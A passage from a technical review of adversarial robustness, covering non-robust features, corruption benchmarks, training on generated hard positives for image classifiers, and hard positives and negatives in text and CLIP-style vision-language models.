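| Contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | 77.28% | 82.92% | 80.95% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in fog and by 9 points on clean pictures, so about half of the loss in fog is part of a general decline. The adversarially trained network lost only 5 points on contrast changes, less than on clean pictures, but the loss may be larger when the changes are severe. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) found a large decline on severe contrast changes, which Yin and colleagues report as a fall from 85.66% to 55.29%.

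To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of equal l2 norm to the pictures, one at a time. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made it much more robust to high frequencies but slightly less robust to the lowest ones. When the researchers added random noise restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many mistakes as the other two.

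Training a network on low-frequency noise can make it worse at recognizing pictures in fog, even though fog is also mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on pictures that contained it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.06% to 90.90% in the lightest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% in the heaviest. Frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, and real fog must differ from the noise in some other way that matters to the network. Yin and colleagues suggest that broad patterns are harder to ignore because natural pictures contain so much of their information at low frequencies.

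Later results are more favourable to adversarial training. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* found that l2 training improved accuracy on every type of corruption it compared, and did better than training with random noise. But accuracy on two individual corruptions, fog and contrast, fell with every method tested, so the choice of corruptions can change the conclusion. Moayeri and colleagues left weather out of their ImageNet-C test, so their finding that robust networks lose no more than expected doesn't cover fog.

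### Features that faint noise can change

A network may rely on fine detail because it is useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

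It is a robust feature if it stays useful after the worst permitted change to each picture:

average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such features, since they help the network label pictures correctly. An attacker can then change them in ways that people don't notice.

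The researchers tested whether these features carry real information about the classes. They added faint noise to each CIFAR-10 training picture to make an ordinary network give it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on normal pictures with their true labels.

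With randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Some of this accuracy might come from slight traces of visible features. But in a second version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned only what dogs look like would then call every real dog a cat. The network was still 43.7% accurate, so the noise must have carried information that also applies to normal pictures.

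One way robust training can add natural failures is by stopping a network from using fine detail that helps it label ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 5,002 photographs that only their ordinary ResNet-50 labelled correctly. Filtering out most of the fine detail reduced that network's accuracy on them from 100% to 23.7%. Its accuracy could only fall, because they had chosen photographs it labelled correctly, but the size of the fall suggests that it needed the fine detail for many of them.

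A feature counts as robust under this definition if the permitted noise can't erase its connection with the class, even if the feature has nothing to do with the object. A snowy background that usually accompanies snowploughs can be robust, because noise of 4/255 doesn't make the snow disappear, but it is also spurious. Robust training doesn't teach the network to ignore the snow, so a school bus in the snow can still be a hard positive.

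### Do all attacks use these features?

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that didn't transfer to other networks. A new network also couldn't learn to classify normal pictures from these examples.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common such examples are. They call them "adversarial bugs", meaning weak points of one trained network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting points. They compared the copies' average output on the original picture with that on the attacked one, and divided the difference by the typical difference in output between clean pictures from the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the copies, so it probably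 used a bug. A score of 1 means it changed their output as much as swapping in a picture of the other class would.

With noise of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. At the usual bound of 8/255, only 0.2% did, so attacks of that strength work almost entirely through features that the copies also use. For an adversarially trained network, the share below 0.1 was 36.6% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Robust training made both kinds of attack harder, and an attacker needed much stronger noise to change the features that the robust copies shared.

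The researchers also checked that the low-scoring pictures were different in kind. They made attacks designed not to affect the copies, then slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the attacked pictures. About 86% of these pictures went back to their original label, whereas about 95% of pictures from ordinary attacks kept the wrong label. A network trained on the non-transferring pictures with their wrong labels did no better than guessing on normal pictures, as Nakkiran had found.

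Crawford and colleagues tested only attacked pictures, but by the same reasoning, a mistake that many networks make on an unedited photograph probably isn't a bug in one of them. Several networks make many of the same mistakes on ImageNet-A, so protection against bugs would probably do little to prevent those mistakes.

### Can researchers remove non-robust features from the data?

Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a training set that contained only robust features. They started from unrelated pictures and changed each one until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal features for it as for a picture from the original training set. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new set had some resistance to attack, which they took as evidence that vulnerability comes partly from the data.

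When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network trained on the edited pictures kept 42.2% accuracy under noise of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 83.2% at 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 used non-robust features, which the first network had learned again from pictures that were supposed to contain none. Only 9.6% of these attacks scored below 0.1, which counts against the explanation that the edited pictures gave no protection against bugs.

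This fits the hypothesis in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognizable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, any picture of a recognizable cat also contains some details that an attacker can exploit. Whether a feature is robust then depends on how the network processes the picture, and editing the pictures won't determine that.

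*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the claim that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose features from them, not only the labels of one dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labels. The relabelling experiment did use labels, so its 43.7% accuracy is consistent with this conclusion. But the conclusion limits what the experiment proves, since a feature can predict CIFAR-10 labels without being useful for much else.

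### Natural mistakes that robust training fixes

Non-robust features can also mislead an ordinary network on pictures that nobody has attacked. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the 2,140 photographs that only their robust ResNet-50 labelled correctly. They call the misleading fine detail a "natural jammer".

With the finest detail filtered out, the ordinary network labelled 31.8% of these photographs correctly. When that detail was moved into other, correctly labelled photographs, the network gave them the original photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail therefore seems to cause errors only in combination with the rest of the original picture.

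Trimming 2% from the edges of every photograph removed 738 of the group's 2,140 photographs and added 873 others. The group also depended heavily on the network's design. Of the photographs in the group for at least one of two designs, typically less than 15% were in it for both.

These results could partly reflect chance differences between networks. The ordinary network already got all 2,140 photographs wrong, so filtering could only improve its score. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points will also disagree on some photographs. Zhang and colleagues compare only ordinary networks with robust ones, so we can't tell how many of the 2,140 corrections come from robust training. Even if all of them do, the robust network made more than twice as many new errors as it corrected.

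### How much of the space a network assigns to each class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently puts in a class, including ones that no camera would take. For "cat", the set contains every input to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough.

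They then measured in how many directions these pictures vary. They computed the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the main directions and combined them into

d = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 3. If one direction has nearly all the variance, d is close to 1.

For real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, d was about 10. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the pictures the network classified as cats varied in almost every direction and looked like noise. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of d, but even the most robust averaged about 250, far above the value for real photographs. A few classes in the most robust networks had lower values, and some of the pictures sampled from those classes resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

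Salvatore and colleagues argue that this causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it. In a simplified model, they show that the distance from a random point to such a region shrinks as d grows, and they found the same pattern in the 18 networks. The pattern in the networks is a correlation, since they differ in many other ways and none was trained specifically to reduce d.

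The measurements are only indirect evidence about natural failures. They show that robust networks still confidently assign classes to many pictures that people wouldn't recognize, so the networks' class boundaries remain very different from human ones. But the search started from random noise, and errors found there may not affect real photographs. A lower d also wouldn't guarantee that a network recognizes a dog in an unusual pose, because a class region can leave out images that belong in it as well as include images that don't.

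## Training on diverse hard positives

If robust classifiers still fail on natural images because their training covers only faint noise, an obvious remedy is to train them on more varied failures. Since the digit experiments of 2016, researchers have tried this on photographs in several ways. Some changed what the attack may do to a picture, some replaced the attack with an image generator, and some changed only how the program mixes attacked pictures with clean ones.

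### Keeping clean and attacked pictures apart

The smallest change to the training loop keeps the usual noise. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, introduced a method called AdvProp. For each batch of clean photographs, the program uses PGD to make an attacked copy, changing each colour value by at most 1 to 4 steps out of 255. The network then trains on both batches with equal weight:

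loss = L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + δ, y)

The program computes new noise for every batch because the network keeps changing. Earlier attempts to train on a mix of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs had made networks less accurate on clean ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, a step inside many networks that subtracts a feature's average over the batch and divides by its spread. If a feature averages 2 on clean pictures and 4 on attacked ones, a shared average of 3 is wrong for both. AdvProp keeps separate averages and spreads for clean and attacked pictures, shares the rest of the network, and discards the statistics for attacked pictures after training.

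The table shows the results for EfficientNet-B7, a large network. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs with those of paintings. In the last column, a lower score is better.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 84.5% | 37.7% | 21.8% | 59.4% |
| Clean and attacked, shared statistics | 85.1% | 40.4% | 25.1% | 56.0% |
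| AdvProp | 85.2% | 44.7% | 26.6% | 52.9% |

AdvProp improved accuracy on the real photographs in ImageNet-A, although it added only faint noise to its training images. It removed about 11% of the network's mistakes. Smaller networks hardly benefited on ImageNet-A, with EfficientNet-B0 going from 6.7% to 7.1% and B3 from 17.9% to 18.0%. Switching from B0 to B7 without AdvProp gained 31 points, far more than AdvProp did. Smaller networks can also gain on other distribution shifts. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method on a ResNet-50 and reported gains of 6.5 points on ImageNet-C and 6.0 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

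These results seem to conflict with the finding that robust networks do worse on ObjectNet. One likely reason is that an AdvProp network never has to classify attacked pictures with the statistics it will use after training, so it can keep using fine detail that noise would destroy. Xie and colleagues aimed to improve recognition rather than defend against attacks, and they did not measure accuracy under attack.

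### Limiting what people notice instead of pixel changes

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, changed the limit on the attack. Their perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel norm with the LPIPS distance:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over d(x̃, x) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ]

d(x̃, x) = ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of a network's internal features for picture x, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The attack may change many pixels, for example by moving an edge or shifting a colour, as long as the features stay similar.

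A program can't clip a picture back to this bound the way it clips colour values. The attack therefore maximizes a score with a penalty for going too far:

(highest wrong-class score − correct-class score) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, the penalty for a picture at distance 0.6 is 1. In every batch, the program runs ten steps of this attack on the pictures that the network already labels correctly and leaves the others unchanged. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 picture instead, clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%.

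The tests used ResNet-50 networks, 100 ImageNet classes and five attacks. Two attacks add pixel noise, one changes the numbers that JPEG compression stores, one bends the picture slightly, and one recolours it. The last column counts a picture only if the network still classifies it correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity noise | l2 noise | JPEG | Bending | Recolouring | All five |
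|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| l2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The perceptual network had not trained on any of the five. Its advantage over the l2 network came entirely from bending and recolouring, and it did slightly worse on noise and JPEG changes.

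The paper reports that the perceptual network averages 46.4% accuracy against unseen attacks and the l2 network averages 31.5%, but the second figure is too low. The l2 network has only four unseen attacks, and the published average appears to divide their sum by five. Dividing by four gives 39.2%. The perceptual network averages 48.6% on the same four attacks, so it leads by about 9 points rather than 15.

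The classifier's accuracy under the attack it trained on depends on which network measures the perceptual distance. With the classifier's own features φ, as in training, its accuracy under the full-strength attack was 39.6%. With AlexNet's features, and the bound adjusted to AlexNet's larger distances, its accuracy was 2.4%. Much of its robustness was therefore specific to the distance measure used in training.

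Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the networks on simulated damage from ImageNet-C, scoring each by how much error the damage added compared with AlexNet. The perceptual network had the best overall score, 0.37, against 0.41 for the l2 network and 0.55 for the ordinary one. But on weather such as fog and snow, the ordinary network did best, with 0.56 against 0.60 for the perceptual network and 0.71 for the l2 network, so perceptual training still did some harm, though less than l2 training. The score also leaves out errors on clean pictures, and the perceptual network makes two and a half times as many of those as the ordinary one. These tests all used altered photographs, so they don't show how the network performs in a new room or from a new camera angle.

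The case for LPIPS rests on a study in which people saw two pictures in turn and said whether they were the same. Each attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Fazlija and colleagues found far weaker correlations in SCOOTER, but they compared individual pictures. A measure that ranks attacks well can still be inaccurate for individual pictures, and training applies it to individual pictures.

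### Changing style and detail with a generator

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, dropped the original photograph altogether. They used StyleGAN, the kind of generator from their 2019 study, whose style variables control broad features and whose noise variables control small details. Starting from a random picture, the program repeats two updates until the classifier fails:

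style ← style − 0.004 · sign(∇ J)

noise ← noise − 0.2 · sign(∇ J)

J is the classifier's loss for the class to which it currently assigns the lowest probability, so lowering J pushes the picture towards that class. For variety, the program alters small groups of the generator's layers separately. It discards any picture that takes ten or more updates, to avoid unrealistic results. The training set is an equal mix of generated pictures and clean photographs, and the program keeps generating new failures as the classifier improves.

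Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of ten kinds of scene from the LSUN dataset. The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 88.9% on clean pictures and 0.0% under the generator attack. The "perceptual" column gives results for an attack from Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Training | Clean | Generator attack | PGD noise | Bending | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
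| Generator attack | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |
| PGD noise | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |

Generative training slightly raised accuracy on clean images, while perceptual training lowered it by 16.5 points. Neither method used PGD noise, bending or recolouring in training. On those three attacks, the generative classifier averaged 46.5% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for the perceptual classifier.

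The accuracies under attack may be too high, though. Poursaeed and colleagues used only PGD for their noise attacks, while Laidlaw and colleagues used the stronger AutoAttack. AdvProp beat PGD training on both clean and attacked pictures, which would be surprising under a demanding test. The perceptual attack that left 28.9% accuracy is probably not the strongest available, since the strongest one reduced the accuracy of Laidlaw and colleagues' own network to 2.4%.

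To study a distribution shift with no attacker, the researchers trained classifiers to tell cars from cats in LSUN photographs and tested them on ImageNet photographs. Generative training raised accuracy from 94.2% to 94.7% on LSUN and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet, so the gap between the two datasets shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.7. The test is also very easy, because the two classes are dissimilar and the photographs are ordinary.

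The comparison network was trained without generated pictures, so we can't tell whether the small gains come from searching for failures or from having more pictures. Poursaeed and colleagues point out that in earlier work with the same kind of generator, training on pictures chosen to fool the classifier could do worse than training on randomly chosen ones.

### Learning what snow or darkness does to a picture

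A company that expects snow can train for snow. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes how to do this when nobody can write down a formula for the change. The relevant chapter of this doctoral thesis is based on *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), a paper by Robey, Hassani and Pappas. The training problem is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

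G is a "model of natural variation", a program that turns a picture x into a changed version of the same scene, and δ is a short code that specifies the change. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, this is ordinary adversarial training. If G rotates the picture by an angle δ, it covers the rotations that Engstrom and colleagues tested.

For snow, the program has to learn G first. It needs one set of pictures in clear weather and one in snow, but they don't have to show the same scenes. A network called MUNIT learns to separate what a picture shows from how it looks, so that it can redraw a sunny street sign with more or less snow. In these experiments δ has only two numbers. G then stays fixed while the classifier trains, which it can do in three ways:

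- Model-based robust training tries k random codes for each picture in the batch and keeps the set of codes that gives the batch the highest total loss.
- Model-based adversarial training uses k steps of gradient ascent to find harmful codes.
- Model-based data augmentation draws k random codes for each picture and trains on all the results, easy or hard.

All three make new variants for every batch. In the experiments, they weight the original images and each set of variants equally in the loss.

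Robey tested small networks on digits, house numbers and traffic signs. On tasks with difficult brightness or contrast, model-based training beat networks trained on norm-bounded noise by as much as 20 to 30 points. On traffic signs in heavier snow than any in the training set, it beat the best other classifiers, including noise-trained ones, by as much as 15 points. These are best cases, not averages, but they are still the largest gains in this group of methods, probably because the training matched the test so closely. The snow result is useful because it shows that a classifier can extrapolate from light snow to heavy snow. But G had already been trained on snow, and there is no reason to expect a learned model of snow to help with a sign photographed from behind a branch.

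Robey also found that a model learned on one dataset can be reused on another without retraining, and that several models can be combined. Covering many conditions therefore takes less work, though someone still has to think of each condition and collect examples of it.

### Diffusion images and diffusion features

The most accurate recent robust classifiers train on large numbers of generated pictures, but these aren't chosen to be hard. In the method that Huang and colleagues build on, a diffusion model generates the pictures once, before training starts. Huang and colleagues used up to 50 million for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for ImageNet. Training mixes these with real photographs and runs a new PGD attack on every batch, so it searches only for failures caused by faint noise.

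Their own addition uses the diffusion model's internal features, which they call its representations:

loss = adversarial training loss − λ · similarity( P(h(x̂)), r(x_t) )

Here h(x̂) is the classifier's list of features for the attacked picture x̂, and r(x_t) is the diffusion model's list for the clean picture with a little random noise added. P is a small network that maps between the two lists, and λ is 1.2. The extra term trains the classifier to represent an attacked picture much as the diffusion model represents the clean one.

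The table shows results for two ImageNet networks trained against l-infinity noise of 4/255. Neither was trained against the l2 attack in the last column, which has a bound of 2.

| Network and training | Clean | l-infinity noise | l2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial training | 71.9% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, with diffusion images | 74.4% | 54.3% | 43.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, with images and features | 76.3% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
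| ViT-B/16, adversarial training | 73.8% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| ViT-B/16, with diffusion images | 74.7% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| ViT-B/16, with images and features | 76.9% | 55.5% | 55.8% |

For ViT-B/16, adding images improved accuracy against the attack used in training but lowered it against l2 noise. Adding features more than reversed that loss. The diffusion model's use of noisy pictures does not by itself explain why its features help. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with a classifier of similar design trained on equally noisy pictures, robust accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, below the 63.4% of a network with no extra term.

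Huang and colleagues did not test any of these networks on natural shifts such as ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C, and they name the focus on l-infinity noise as a limitation. The gains in clean accuracy are encouraging, since accuracy on shifted photographs often rises with accuracy on ordinary ones. But the noise-resistant ConvNeXt-L that did badly on ObjectNet had scored well on both clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, so neither score can replace a test on natural shifts.

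### How training on generated failures goes wrong

Generated pictures contain traces that photographs don't, and a network may learn from those traces. Poursaeed and colleagues trained networks on pictures made with a GAN-based attack by Song and colleagues. This raised accuracy against the attack from 12.8% to 84.5% on handwritten digits, but error on ordinary digits also rose, from 0.5% to 1.8%, and accuracy on ordinary house numbers and faces fell by more than a percentage point. When the researchers compared the internal features of face pictures, those made with Song and colleagues' method formed groups separate from the real ones, while those made with the researchers' own method mixed with the real ones.

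They blame poor picture quality, but wrong labels could have the same effect, since viewers in Song and colleagues' tests often rejected the intended label. Discarding pictures after ten updates probably helps with both problems, but it keeps only failures that are easy to reach.

Perceptual training carries a similar risk. To save time, its attack skips the step that would bring each picture back within the bound, so some training pictures lie outside it. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored that step on CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that were still classified correctly under all four attacks in the test fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. The robustness depended heavily on training with changes larger than the stated limit. The study doesn't show how many of these larger changes preserved the label, because its viewers judged whether pictures looked the same and never named the object. Robey's method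 assumes that every code δ preserves the label, but a strong enough blizzard can hide a traffic sign completely.

Generated images can also be too easy to classify. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that classifiers recognize diffusion-generated training images more easily than real ones. Training on millions of them may improve robustness to noise, but they may include few of the odd poses and cluttered scenes that make classifiers fail on natural images.

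Even when the labels are right, training on one kind of image change often does little to protect a network against other kinds. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on recolouring attacks of twice the usual strength, and it was 81.2% accurate under recolouring but 0.3% accurate under bending. They trained another network on the most damaging of four attacks for each picture. It classified 21.4% of pictures correctly under all four attacks, about as many as a network trained on perceptual attacks did, but the strongest perceptual attack cut the four-attack network's accuracy to 1.1%.

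Fine-tuning changes a network's robustness even without any generated failures. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 pretrained networks as they were fine-tuned for new tasks on ordinary pictures. On one set of objects, accuracy under noise of 1/255 typically rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, although clean accuracy had reached about 90%. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture, such as sketches, had no such peak and closely followed clean accuracy. A network fine-tuned on hard positives could therefore look better or worse because of when training stopped, unless researchers compare it with one fine-tuned for the same number of steps on ordinary photographs.

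## Hard positives in text and vision-language models

Text has no equivalent of image noise too faint to see, because a reader can see every changed word. A hard positive in language is a rewording that keeps the meaning, or at least stays true, but that a model treats as different. For example, a film review classifier might correctly label "a dreadful, boring movie" as negative but label "a dreadful, tedious movie" as positive. The opposite is a hard negative, a small edit that makes a sentence false, such as changing "brown grass" to "blue grass" in the caption of a photograph of a brown lawn.

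### Word changes made by programs and by people

Attack programs for text often replace words until the classifier changes its answer. TextFooler, for example, ranks words by their importance to the classifier and swaps the important ones for words of similar meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared four such programs with 43 crowd workers, using 170 film reviews. The workers were told to preserve the meaning, and they could replace words but not add or delete any. They saw the classifier's new prediction after each round of changes. Other people then rated how favourable each altered review was.

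| Who changed the words | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment, of those | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which is the share of reviews that became hard positives. People did worst, although they needed only about 11 queries per success, while some programs needed thousands. In most comparisons, raters found the human and machine versions about equally natural.

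TextFooler's 93% figure depends on the task. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) used TextFooler on a task in which a classifier decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They checked 100 altered examples and found the intended label correct for only 51%. A single word can decide whether a short statement follows from another, while a long review can still be unfavourable after losing several words.

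Sinha and colleagues also trained on these attacks. Their starting classifier, already trained on one round of human-written attacks, scored 32.5% and 29.4% on two later rounds. Adding TextFooler examples changed the scores to 27.9% and 30.3%, no better than guessing among three answers. Adding examples from a text generator trained to imitate the human attacks raised the scores to 43.4% and 39.9%. Wrong labels don't fully explain the difference, because a simpler imitation method had correct labels only 39% of the time and still reached 39.1% and 40.2%. As with images, training on one kind of change did little to protect against another. But the human attacks were collected in advance, so these scores don't measure how well the retrained classifiers would handle new attacks aimed at them.

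### Three captions for one photograph

CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores the match by how closely the lists point in the same direction. Many tests of such models give the model one true caption and one hard negative, and count a success if the true caption scores higher. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a hard positive. For the brown lawn, the captions are "brown grass", "blue grass" and "chestnut grass". With s for the score, c for the original caption, cₚ for the hard positive and cₙ for the hard negative, the model has to satisfy

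s(c) > s(cₙ) and s(cₚ) > s(cₙ)

There are six ways to rank three captions, and the false one comes last in two of them, so random scores succeed 33.3% of the time. In another two, the false caption ranks between the true ones. Kamath and colleagues call the share of such cases "brittleness", because the model has accepted one true caption and rejected the other.

They made 27,443 hard positives by replacing a word or phrase and 28,748 by reordering a caption. For example, they reordered "the crouched cat and the open door" as "the open door and the crouched cat", and the false version was "the open cat and the crouched door". On samples of 100, both human annotators in a pair ranked the captions correctly for 97% of the replacements and all of the reorderings.

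The table shows results for replacements. Other researchers had made SVLC and DAC-LLM by fine-tuning CLIP with hard negatives. Kamath and colleagues trained the three versions listed below them in the table.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Both true captions beat it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
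| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Hard positives only | 58.5% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Both | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Random scores | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points with two captions but by only 2 with three. Random scores also lose 16.7 points when a third caption is added, so some drop is expected. DAC-LLM's much larger drop of 38.7 points is strong evidence of a special problem with synonyms, while CLIP's drop of 14.9 points is not. On average, DAC-LLM gave the original captions a score of 0.160, the false ones 0.134 and the true rewordings 0.131.

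### Why training on one side makes a model oversensitive

In hard-negative training, every edited caption is false, so a model can do well by detecting edits without learning which ones make a caption false. Training on hard positives alone teaches a model that edits never make a caption false. That version had the lowest brittleness in the table but was worse than CLIP at rejecting false captions. The version trained on both kinds did best on the three-caption test, but it scored about 5 points lower on the two-caption test than the version trained on hard negatives alone.

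Adversarial training on images is one-sided in the other direction, because every image changed within the norm bound keeps its original label. Tramèr and colleagues found the corresponding fault in robust digit classifiers, which kept predicting the original digit after the image had changed enough for people to see a different one. In both cases, the training examples near a boundary all came from one side of it, so they gave the model little information about where the boundary should be.

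The remedy was only partly successful. On reordered captions, the version trained on both kinds scored 61.1%, the same as DAC-LLM. It classified 49.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, down from CLIP's 63.3%, but fine-tuning CLIP on the same training images with ordinary captions had already lowered accuracy to 53.2%. The replacement test is less diverse than its size suggests. It uses 38 fixed substitutions, and seven colour words account for about four-fifths of the changes to attributes. "White" becomes "ivory" 2,742 times, including in "ivory toilet", so a model may give some of these captions a low score because the wording is rare.

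Kamath and colleagues also conclude that training on freely rewritten true captions makes oversensitivity worse, but their results are mixed. Adding such captions to SVLC's training lowered its brittleness on replacements from 39.9% to 29.8% but raised it on reorderings from 20.8% to 22.8%.

Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found the main pattern on a different pair of tests. SugarCrepe has one true and one false caption per picture, and SugarCrepe++ adds a second true caption in different words. When the false caption was made by replacing part of the true one, DAC-LLM scored 89.4% on SugarCrepe, above CLIP's 80.0%, but only 53.7% on SugarCrepe++, below CLIP's 69.5%.

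Their own method joins two photographs side by side and trains on four true captions and one false one. One true caption reverses the order of two sentences, and the false one swaps a word between them. Adding only the false caption improved results on SugarCrepe, but results on SugarCrepe++ improved only with the extra true captions. The full method raised the SugarCrepe++ scores of CLIPS, a newer relative of CLIP, from 79.3% to 84.9% for replacements and from 60.6% to 75.1% for swaps.

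Hard negatives may not be necessary. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match a picture with its whole caption and with each short phrase in the caption, such as "a red couch". The model scored 79.7% on SugarCrepe++ replacements and 55.2% on swaps, compared with 73.5% and 49.8% when fine-tuned on the same data without the phrases.

### Measuring paraphrases and false edits separately

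Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measures the two sides of the boundary separately. For each of 40,000 photographs I with a human caption c, a program writes paraphrases c′, such as "a photo of" followed by the caption, and false versions c† with a different object, colour or number. The two main measures are

score change under paraphrase = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

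score drop under a false edit = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†)

A good model has a small first value and a large second value. Lee also reports how often the original caption scores higher than the false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Model | Change under paraphrase | Drop under false edit | Original scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
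| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 89.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 46.4% |
| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 53.8% |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

Models can spread their scores over different ranges, so comparing the two measures within a row is safer than comparing one measure between rows. A false edit moves EVA02-CLIP's score six times as far as a paraphrase does, and CLIP's three times as far. The averages hide a weakness with numbers. When the false edit changes a count, the smaller CLIP model's score drops by only 0.004, half as much as it typically moves under a harmless paraphrase. EVA02-CLIP's paraphrase figure is low mostly because of simple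 wrappers like "a photo of". It roughly doubles, from 0.004 to 0.009, with synonyms and changes of sentence structure.

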